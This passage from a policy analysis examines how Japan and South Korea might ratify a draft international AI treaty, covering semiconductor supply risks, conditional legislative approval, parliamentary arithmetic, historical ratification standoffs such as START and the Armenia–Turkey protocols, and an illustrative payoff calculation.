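In 2019 Japan could approve orders and lift its own restrictions. Under the draft treaty, it would normally refuse them and could not restore supplies by itself, even if a Korean factory had run out of photoresist. Koreans would find it harder to call the refusal a political attack, since the rule would apply to every country outside the treaty. Japan would also have a better defence at the WTO than in 2019, because it could point to a published rule that other governments had accepted.

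This could happen even if South Korea did not reject the treaty. The Assembly approved RCEP, the regional trade agreement, seven months after the Diet did. A similar gap between the two ratifications of an AI treaty could be longer than the shelf life of any photoresist Korean factories had stockpiled.

Japanese companies would lose sales as well, as the makers of hydrogen fluoride did after 2019. This would give Diet members a commercial reason to want both countries to join at the same time, even if they trusted Korean promises completely. The Assembly might see an advantage in waiting while Japan was still outside the treaty, but once Japan had joined, it would come under pressure to hurry because each month of delay would put more supplies at risk.

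Micron and CXMT could gain, because inspectors could trace their memory from the start of production. But Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, and the members could not quickly replace it. Seoul could use that to bargain for better terms, unless the council had cut chip production so far that Micron and CXMT could supply most of the HBM still needed.

#### Only South Korea joins

Inspectors would enter Korean plants but not Japanese ones. South Korea would normally have to refuse to sell AI chips to Japan. HBM is memory, so it may not fit the draft's definition of an AI chip. It would still count as an advanced chip, so Korean companies would need permission to ship it to Japan.

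The draft limits sales to outsiders but not purchases from them, so South Korea could keep buying Japanese photoresist. But METI would keep every power it had in 2019, and Japan would have no obligations to South Korea under the treaty. If South Korea refused to sell Japan chips or memory, METI could delay photoresist shipments in response. An Assembly member has the most to fear from this case, because South Korea would be bound by the treaty while Japan could still retaliate.

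If the United States joined the treaty and Japan did not, Japanese makers of chipmaking machines might win customers in other non-member countries, where their American competitors could no longer sell freely. That advantage might not last. MIRI recommends that members ban imports of AI services from countries that stay out, and add sanctions and visa bans for those that hold large numbers of advanced chips and still refuse to join. Japan would probably not accept such measures from its main ally for long.

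#### Neither joins

If Japan and South Korea both stayed outside the treaty, they could trade with each other as they do now, but both would lose most of their access to Nvidia's processors and to American chip-making machines. Both would face the pressure that MIRI proposes for countries that don't join.

Staying outside the treaty would not protect Korean exports either. If the council limited the number of AI chips, the companies that make AI processors would order less HBM, whether or not the Assembly had approved the treaty. Each country would also know that the other could end its own difficulties by joining, and that the country still outside might then lose its neighbour's supplies too. The two governments would therefore have a reason to agree on their plans before either legislature voted.

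### How common rules might protect both

Supporters of a treaty could argue that it would make a repeat of 2019 less likely. METI cited "inappropriate cases" that year without disclosing them, whereas an international inspectorate could have examined both countries' records and reported whether anyone had diverted the chemicals.

Belfield's agency would suit this purpose well. If an agency that Japan had helped set up had certified Korea's system after the 2020 reforms, METI would have found it much harder to keep its restrictions.

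MIRI's draft would also speed up complaints. A government would have to acknowledge another member's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer did not settle the matter, the Executive Council could take it up. No government could block this the way South Korea blocked arbitration in 2019, because the council would already exist and nobody would have to appoint its members.

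But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a decision. South Korea might also have no case to bring, because the draft sets out when members may sell chips and machines to one another but never obliges them to sell. METI could demand an individual licence for every photoresist contract and take 90 days over each one without breaching any article. As written, the draft would do more to cut off a country that didn't join than to stop one member from cutting off another.

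### The clauses that would decide it

Negotiators could change this, and some of the wording already exists in an earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That version, published on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives smaller countries more say and has no entry-into-force clause. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected to represent the world's regions, and it decides most matters by majority. Japan and South Korea could each win a seat, but neither is sure of one.

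| Subject | MIRI's draft of November 2025 | What would protect both countries better |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods | Machines named, materials left open | A fixed list that says whether photoresist is on it |
| Machine sales between members | Consent of both the United States and China | A decision by an agency on the risk of diversion or withdrawal, as in the earlier text |
| A member's own export controls | No limit | A duty to license sales to other members by a deadline, unless inspectors find diversion |
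| Countries that join late | No transition period | Continued supply to a country that has signed while its legislature considers the treaty |
| Information from monitoring | All of it to the United States and China | Release only of what is needed to prove a violation, which the earlier text provides for declared training runs |

The limit on members' own export controls would do most to ease South Korean fears, because it is the only clause that would restrain METI, Japan's trade ministry, once both countries had joined. Japan might resist it, because it has defended its export licences on security grounds and would not easily let outside inspectors overrule its licensing officials. South Korea might hesitate too, because the clause would also bind its own trade ministry.

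The transition period would be easier to agree on. A short one would weaken the treaty very little, and it would prevent an ordinary delay in the Assembly or the Diet from causing a shortage. It would have to end on a fixed date, because otherwise a government could sign the treaty and keep its supplies without ever ratifying it.

Later changes to the treaty could undo any of these protections. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China alone can amend the agreement, and the technical body can change definitions unless one of them objects. The Diet could approve a treaty that didn't restrict photoresist, and Japan could later have to withhold it from countries outside the treaty without the Diet having voted on the change. Under the earlier text, Japan or South Korea could block an amendment by rejecting it within 90 days, although a majority of the council could still change technical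 definitions. A legislature that cared about a particular material would therefore want the treaty itself, rather than an annex, to name it.

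## How a legislature can make its approval wait for another country

A legislature that wants another country to commit first can make its own approval wait in several ways, which differ mainly in who can end the wait.

| Method | What holds up the treaty | Who can end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Binding condition in the approval | The government may not ratify, or may not deposit its ratification, until a stated event has happened | The other country, or the legislature in a new vote |
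| Supplementary resolution | Nothing in law, since the resolution is a request | The government |
| Delayed vote | The government has no approval to act on | Whoever controls the legislature's timetable |
| Approval with the deposit held back | The government keeps the signed ratification at home | The government |
| Treaty clause naming required parties | The treaty binds nobody until the named states have ratified | The last of those states |

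If both legislatures set a binding condition, its wording can determine whether either country is able to ratify. Suppose the Diet let the Cabinet deposit Japan's ratification only after South Korea had deposited its own, and the National Assembly set the same condition in reverse. Neither government could ever deposit, even though both legislatures had approved the treaty. If each condition instead required only the other legislature's approval, both would be met as soon as both had approved. A condition that the two governments deposit on the same day would also work.

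### What the Diet could attach

Japan's constitution has no provision on conditional approval. *条約再論* (Kai 2016), an article in a Nihon University law journal, reports the government's official reading that Diet members vote on the text of a bill, but with a treaty they vote only on whether the Cabinet may conclude it. They therefore seem able only to approve or reject a treaty.

Kai disagrees, and would let the Diet attach any condition that the government could still meet when it ratifies. For a treaty with one other country, the Diet could even ask for changes to the text. If the other country refuses, the conditional approval counts as a rejection, and if it agrees but wants something new in return, the Diet must vote again. A treaty among many states can no longer be changed by that stage, so demanding changes counts as a rejection from the start. The Diet could still ask the Cabinet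 to declare how it understands a clause or, if the treaty allows, to exclude one.

All of these conditions concern content. A condition about timing should be easier to defend, though this is an inference from Kai's argument. The Cabinet can choose the day it deposits a ratification, so it has the power to meet such a condition. A Cabinet that disliked the condition could still cite the official reading and treat conditional approval as rejection.

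The Diet would also have to set the condition before the Cabinet concludes the treaty. Kai argues that if the Cabinet sought approval only afterward, Japan would normally remain bound even if the Diet refused. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can use a fault in its own procedure to escape a treaty only if the fault was obvious to the other side.

A supplementary resolution is the usual Japanese way to record a reservation without stopping a measure. In September 2015 a committee of the House of Councillors attached one to the government's divisive security bills. Three small opposition parties had bargained for more Diet oversight of troop deployments, and the Cabinet formally promised to respect their agreement with the governing parties. The resolution did not change the law, but a later Cabinet would find it embarrassing to break that public promise. Diet members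 could use the same kind of resolution to ask that Japan deposit its ratification of an AI treaty together with South Korea.

Delay works best in the lower house because the upper house has a 30-day limit. A measure the Diet has not passed lapses at the end of the session unless members vote to carry it over.

### What the Assembly could attach

South Korea's constitution has no provision on conditional consent either. Jung and Cho (2019), in *국제협정 체결·비준시 국회 동의 대상 및 기준에 대한 연구*, explain the Assembly's right to consent to treaties as a check meant to ensure that the President uses the treaty power properly. A member could argue that this right covers conditions, because a condition is a milder check than refusal. The President's lawyers could reply that the constitution leaves ratification, including its timing, to the President. These arguments are guesses, but they suggest that a binding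 condition would start a constitutional dispute as well as a diplomatic one.

The Korean counterpart of a supplementary resolution is a "supplementary opinion", which members attach to a formal decision, usually in committee. Kim Se-jin, Chang and Cha (2009) found in *국회 부대의견의 법적 성격에 관한 연구* that these opinions were becoming more common, largely because minority members used them for views that the majority had kept out of the decision. Lawyers disagreed about whether the opinions were binding, although newspapers criticised the government for ignoring them. The majority would therefore give up little by accepting an opinion that asked the President to wait for Japan, and the President could probably disregard it.

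The simplest way for South Korea's National Assembly to wait for another country is to delay its own vote, as it did on a free-trade agreement with the United States. The two governments signed the agreement in 2007, and Korean parties argued openly for years over whether to approve it before the US Congress did. The Assembly's foreign affairs committee passed it in April 2009, but the full Assembly did not vote until November 2011, six weeks after Congress had approved it. Waiting for Congress was only one cause of the delay, because the two governments also renegotiated parts of the text during that time.

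The end of the Assembly's term at least limits delay, but the US Senate has no such limit. A treaty stays before the Senate until it acts or returns the treaty to the President. Some of the treaties it returned in the mid-twentieth century dated from as early as 1910, according to GPO's *Treaties*, a chapter of a guide to Senate procedure.

The Senate also has the longest experience of binding conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) traces them to 1795, when senators approved a commercial treaty with Britain on condition that part of one article be suspended. Foreigners then thought the practice peculiar to America, but legislatures in many countries have since adopted it. Some conditions require the President to certify something to the Senate before ratifying, and the Senate could use one to require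 that another country act first. The President may still decline to ratify if the condition is unacceptable.

### Who could insist on it now

The table shows the seats that parties won at the most recent election for each chamber. Japan elected its lower house in February 2026 and half of its upper house in July 2025, and South Korea elected its National Assembly in April 2024. By-elections and changes of party have since altered some totals slightly.

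| Chamber | Governing parties | Likeliest partner | Everyone else | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives, 465 seats | LDP 316 (68%), Japan Innovation Party 36 (8%) | Democratic Party for the People 28 (6%) | 85 (18%) | 233 for a treaty, 310 to override the upper house on a bill |
| House of Councillors, 248 seats | LDP and Japan Innovation Party, about 120 (48%) | Democratic Party for the People, about 25 (10%) | About 103 (42%) | 125 |
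| National Assembly, 300 seats | Democratic Party 175 (58%) | Rebuilding Korea Party 12 (4%) | 113 (38%), of which the conservative People Power Party 108 | 151 for a treaty, 180 to overcome obstruction |

The Japanese opposition could not impose a condition. The LDP alone has enough votes in the lower house to approve a treaty. It also holds more than two-thirds of the seats there, so it can override the upper house on the law needed to carry the treaty out. The upper house could delay that law by at most 60 days, after which the lower house may treat it as rejected and pass it again. The opposition is also divided, according to *Japans Opposition ist so tief gespalten wie noch nie* (Ziegler, 2026).

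Prime Minister Takaichi's government would still rather have a majority in both houses than use an override, and it relies on the Democratic Party for the People (DPFP) to get one. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc, DPFP agree to cut 31 lower house seats* (2026) reports that the two ruling parties and the DPFP agreed in October on a bill to remove 31 of the 176 lower-house seats that parties win by their share of the vote. The lower house passed it on 1 December, according to News On Japan's *Lower House Passes Bill to Cut 31 Proportional Representation Seats*. Because the government relies on its votes, the DPFP could ask for a supplementary resolution on Korea and would probably get one.

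An effective demand that South Korea ratify first would have to come from inside the LDP. The party's General Council, a body of senior members, by custom approves every measure before the Cabinet sends it to the Diet. Members who wanted South Korea to go first could hold up the treaty there, out of public view, and it would reach the Diet late. This is an inference from how the party works.

In Seoul the President's own party has a majority with 24 seats to spare, so the People Power Party could not attach a condition by itself either, but it could obstruct. Kikuchi (2015), in *「国会先進化法」と韓国国会*, describes a 2012 law under which a majority party needs three-fifths of the votes to push a bill past a determined minority. If a minority used those rules against a treaty, the Democratic Party would be five votes short on the 2024 figures, and the Rebuilding Korea Party would be the obvious source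 of those votes. That party could then ask that Japan ratify first, and it would have a motive to do so because its best-known politician, Cho Kuk, was turned away at a Tokyo airport in November 2026.

These numbers will be out of date before any treaty reaches a vote. South Korea elects a new Assembly in April 2028, and half of Japan's upper house faces election that summer. For now, though, the government or governing party in each country would decide whether to wait.

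### Russia's conditions on START I and START II

Legislatures have made treaties wait for another country. The clearest cases are the two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I and START II, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

On 4 November 1992 Russia's parliament approved START I but barred the government from exchanging ratifications until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed START I in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in Russia and those three states. All four agreed in May 1992 to take over START I, and the three smaller states promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

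Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and Kazakhstan in early 1994, but Ukraine bargained. In November 1993 its parliament approved START I with 13 conditions, including a claim that the promise to give up all the weapons did not bind it. Russia and the United States refused to accept this. In January 1994 the Ukrainian, Russian and American presidents agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia and receive fuel for its nuclear power stations, American aid and security assurances. Ukraine's parliament then dropped the conditions and, that November, voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. START I entered into force on 5 December 1994, 25 months after the Russian vote.

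The condition secured Ukraine's ratification, which the United States helped to pay for. But it could not control how the parties behaved later, and Russia broke the assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014. Diet members who doubt that Seoul would keep its word would face the same limit.

By contrast, Russia's lower house, the Duma, repeatedly put off its vote on START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin had signed in January 1993 and the US Senate had approved in January 1996. Two of the delays came after American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 and after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, neither of which had anything to do with the number of missiles in the treaty.

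When the Duma approved START II in April 2000, it allowed Russia to exchange ratifications only after the United States had ratified several agreements from 1997. One would have given both sides more time to destroy their missiles. Others concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences and which many Republican senators wanted to end. President Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, where they would very probably have failed. The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

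In 1992 the Russian parliament approved START I on the condition that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which their governments had already promised to do and Washington also wanted. In 2000 it approved START II on the condition that the US Senate approve agreements on missile defence, a different subject on which the Senate did not want to vote.

### Armenia and Turkey wait for each other

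The closest parallel to Japan and South Korea is Armenia and Turkey, two neighbours with a bitter history whose parliaments each watched what the other did. Turkey had closed the border in 1993 in support of Azerbaijan, which was fighting Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. On 10 October 2009 the two foreign ministers signed two protocols in Zurich. One was to establish diplomatic relations, and the other was to open the border within two months of taking effect.

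The protocols needed approval by both parliaments and would take effect only after the two countries exchanged ratifications, so neither could be bound alone. The protocols did not mention Nagorno-Karabakh.

Turkey's government sent the protocols with Armenia to its parliament within two weeks, but Prime Minister Erdoğan said parliament would not approve them without progress on an Armenian withdrawal. Azerbaijan, which sells Turkey gas, had objected strongly to opening the border. Armenian leaders replied that their parliament would act once Turkey's had. In January 2010 Armenia's Constitutional Court upheld the protocols, but its ruling protected Armenia's campaign for recognition of the 1915 genocide, and Turkey complained that the court had added conditions.

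President Sargsyan suspended the process in April 2010, withdrew the protocols from parliament in 2015 and declared them void in March 2018. Neither parliament had held a final vote.

A prime minister's statement on one side and an answering statement on the other had the same effect as conditions written into the parliaments' approvals, although neither parliament had written any. These implied conditions were harder to meet than the Russian condition of 1992 because nobody had defined how much progress would be enough. Going first can also still be politically damaging when a country is legally protected against being bound alone. One party had already left Armenia's governing coalition over the talks.

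Neither Japan nor South Korea has an ally like Azerbaijan, with a strong interest in keeping the two countries apart. But a politician could still demand undefined "progress" on one of their several disputes, such as the compensation of forced labourers or the ban on Fukushima seafood.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other first

Argentina and Brazil were military rivals, and by the 1980s both could enrich uranium in plants that no international inspector visited. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco was meant to keep Latin America free of nuclear weapons. A state that ratified it was not bound until every country in the region had also ratified and several other conditions had been met, unless it waived these requirements for itself. Most governments waived them. Argentina signed the treaty but did not ratify it. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver, so the treaty did not bind it for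 a quarter of a century.

Argentina and Brazil agreed to nuclear inspections without either government demanding that the other go first. Their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites in the late 1980s. In July 1991 the governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Both congresses approved the agreement, and it took effect that December. The two countries also signed an agreement to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it took effect in March 1994.

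They then went back to the regional treaty and, with Chile, obtained amendments in 1992 that better protected their industrial secrets during inspections. Argentina ratified the treaty in January 1994 and waived the remaining conditions, and Brazil issued its waiver that May.

By that time each country had seen inside the other's plants, so joining the zone added little risk. Civilian governments had also replaced military ones in both countries, and neither country had weapons to give up, which made joining easier. Japan and South Korea might start in a similar way, with joint checks on where controlled chemicals and chips end up. The two governments could begin these checks under existing law, but letting Japanese officials into a Samsung plant would raise the same fear of commercial spying that the 1992 amendments were meant to calm.

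### Two governments deposit on the same day

The Paris Agreement could enter into force only after at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, had joined. China and the United States together accounted for about 38%. For years opponents of action in each country had pointed to the other as a reason to do nothing. In March 2016 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that both countries would join that year, and on 3 September, in Hangzhou, they together handed the UN Secretary-General the documents formally joining the agreement. It entered into force two months later.

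Obama and Xi could join the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou because neither depended on a hostile legislature. The standing committee of China's parliament approved the agreement on the day of the ceremony. Obama treated it as something a president could accept alone and did not ask the Senate. That made it as easy for the United States to leave as to join, and it has withdrawn twice since. An AI treaty with real limits would need votes in Tokyo and Seoul, so Hangzhou is a guide only to the last step, when both countries formally join.

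The Non-Proliferation Treaty could enter into force only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. The US Senate approved it in March 1969, but President Nixon held back the American ratification. He and the Soviet head of state signed their ratification documents on the same day in November, and the two governments deposited them on the same day in March 1970, when the treaty took effect. The Senate did not need to make its approval conditional on Soviet ratification, because the treaty already required both countries to ratify and the President was willing to wait.

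The US Senate has also rejected such a condition. In April 1997, five days before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, the text before the Senate would have kept the United States out until Russia had ratified. Supporters of the convention argued that this condition would let Russia decide when the United States could join and would exclude American inspectors from the early work. Senators removed it by 66 votes to 34, and Russia ratified the convention that November.

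### What the stalled cases had in common

START I, START II and the Armenian–Turkish protocols all required an exchange of ratifications, so no country could be legally bound alone. The parliaments that waited were therefore using the delay as leverage to seek a neighbour's disarmament, limits on missile defence, or a withdrawal from disputed land. The Senate's 1997 debate is the main case here in which members feared being held to limits that a rival had not accepted, and most senators voted to go ahead.

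What a legislature demanded seems to have mattered more than the legal form of the demand. The waits ended when the other government had already promised the event or wanted it for itself, and when anyone could see whether it had happened. Ratification meets that test, but "progress" in Nagorno-Karabakh did not. The Duma's condition in 2000 failed because it depended on senators who opposed what it required. Money also helped, since Ukraine acted when others paid it to.

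These few cases are well known, and well-known cases tend to be dramatic. Many governments have probably delayed a ratification for a few weeks to coordinate with a neighbour without anyone writing about it. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing how a wait can fail than for estimating how often waits fail.

This suggests that if the Japanese or South Korean legislature asked only for the other country's ratification, the request would do little harm, because the other legislature could satisfy it with one vote. A request that Japan first apologise for its colonial rule, or that South Korea first guarantee what its courts will do, would be much closer to the demands that sank the 2009 protocols. This inference assumes that both governments want the treaty.

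### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers can show how much the treaty's own entry rule matters. Suppose each country values a treaty that binds both at 10, being bound alone at −6, and staying out at 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other country ratifies.

If the treaty binds each country as soon as it ratifies, a country that ratifies gains 10 if the other does too and loses 6 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the other ratifies, the expected gain is 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 6, which is positive only when *p* is above 37.5%. Two legislatures that each put the other's chances at 30% would both stay out, although each would gain 10 if both joined, and each would take the other's absence as proof that it had been right to stay out.

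If Japan and South Korea are both required parties, the treaty binds neither until both have ratified. Approving first might still do some harm, such as causing a quarrel at home over a treaty that never takes effect. If that harm is set at 0.5, the expected gain from approving is 10*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 10.5*p* − 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.5/10.5, about 5%.

| Chance that the other country ratifies | Expected value if each is bound on ratifying | Expected value if neither is bound until both ratify |
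|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5.2 | About 0 |
| 20% | −2.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.75 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Penalties for outsiders also lower the threshold, but by less. If a country that stays out while its neighbour joins loses 4, perhaps because it can no longer buy chip-making machines, staying out is worth −4*p* instead of 0. Approving is then the better choice when 16*p* − 6 is greater than −4*p*, that is, when *p* is above 30%.

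The calculation so far compares approving with staying out for good. A legislature can also wait to see whether the other country ratifies, and then follow. If the other country has a chance *q* of ratifying on its own, and following later has no disadvantage, waiting is worth 10*q*. Going first makes sense only if it makes the other country more likely to ratify. Suppose that approval by the Diet would raise South Korea's chance of ratifying to 80%. Under a treaty that binds on ratification, Japan should go first only if that chance would otherwise be below 68%. Under the required-party rule, the threshold is 79%, so Japan should go first even if doing so makes South Korea only slightly more likely to ratify.

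The calculation leaves out, among other things, differences in legislators' values and the benefits an AI treaty might bring either country from its other members even if its neighbour stayed out. The gap between the two thresholds would remain under most changes to the calculation, because it comes from removing the largest loss.

### The price of a veto

A required-party clause gives each country a veto over the whole treaty, and a country with a veto can ask for concessions in return for not using it. In the same example, once South Korea has approved the treaty, Japan could ask Seoul to lift the seafood ban before the Diet votes. Lifting the ban would reduce the Korean government's payoff by 3. Seoul would end up with 7 if it agreed and −0.5 if it refused and Japan stayed out, so it would be better off agreeing to any demand that reduced its payoff by less than 10.5.

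Either Japan or South Korea could be the holdout. If both foresee this, each has a reason to vote last, so a clause that removes the fear of being bound alone gives them another reason to wait. Ukraine held out in this way in 1993. The other members would suffer too, since a dispute over fish between Japan and South Korea could keep the treaty from binding the United States or China. A similar problem has kept the nuclear test-ban treaty from taking effect.

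Without the clause, a late ratifier could in principle demand even more. A country already bound alone, and losing 6 as a result, would gain from any deal in which it gave up less than 16. But few legislatures would put their country in that position, so such demands would be rare.

Negotiators can limit the veto while keeping most of the protection. They could make Japan and South Korea required parties for only the first two years, after which the treaty would take effect among the countries that had ratified it. They could let the treaty start without the pair but suspend its chip-export rules for either until both had joined. Or the two governments could agree on a date for depositing their ratifications together and ask both legislatures to vote before it, which would leave neither legislature much time to demand concessions. The last option needs no change to the treaty, but it requires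 both governments to control their legislatures' timetables, as they appear to in December 2026.
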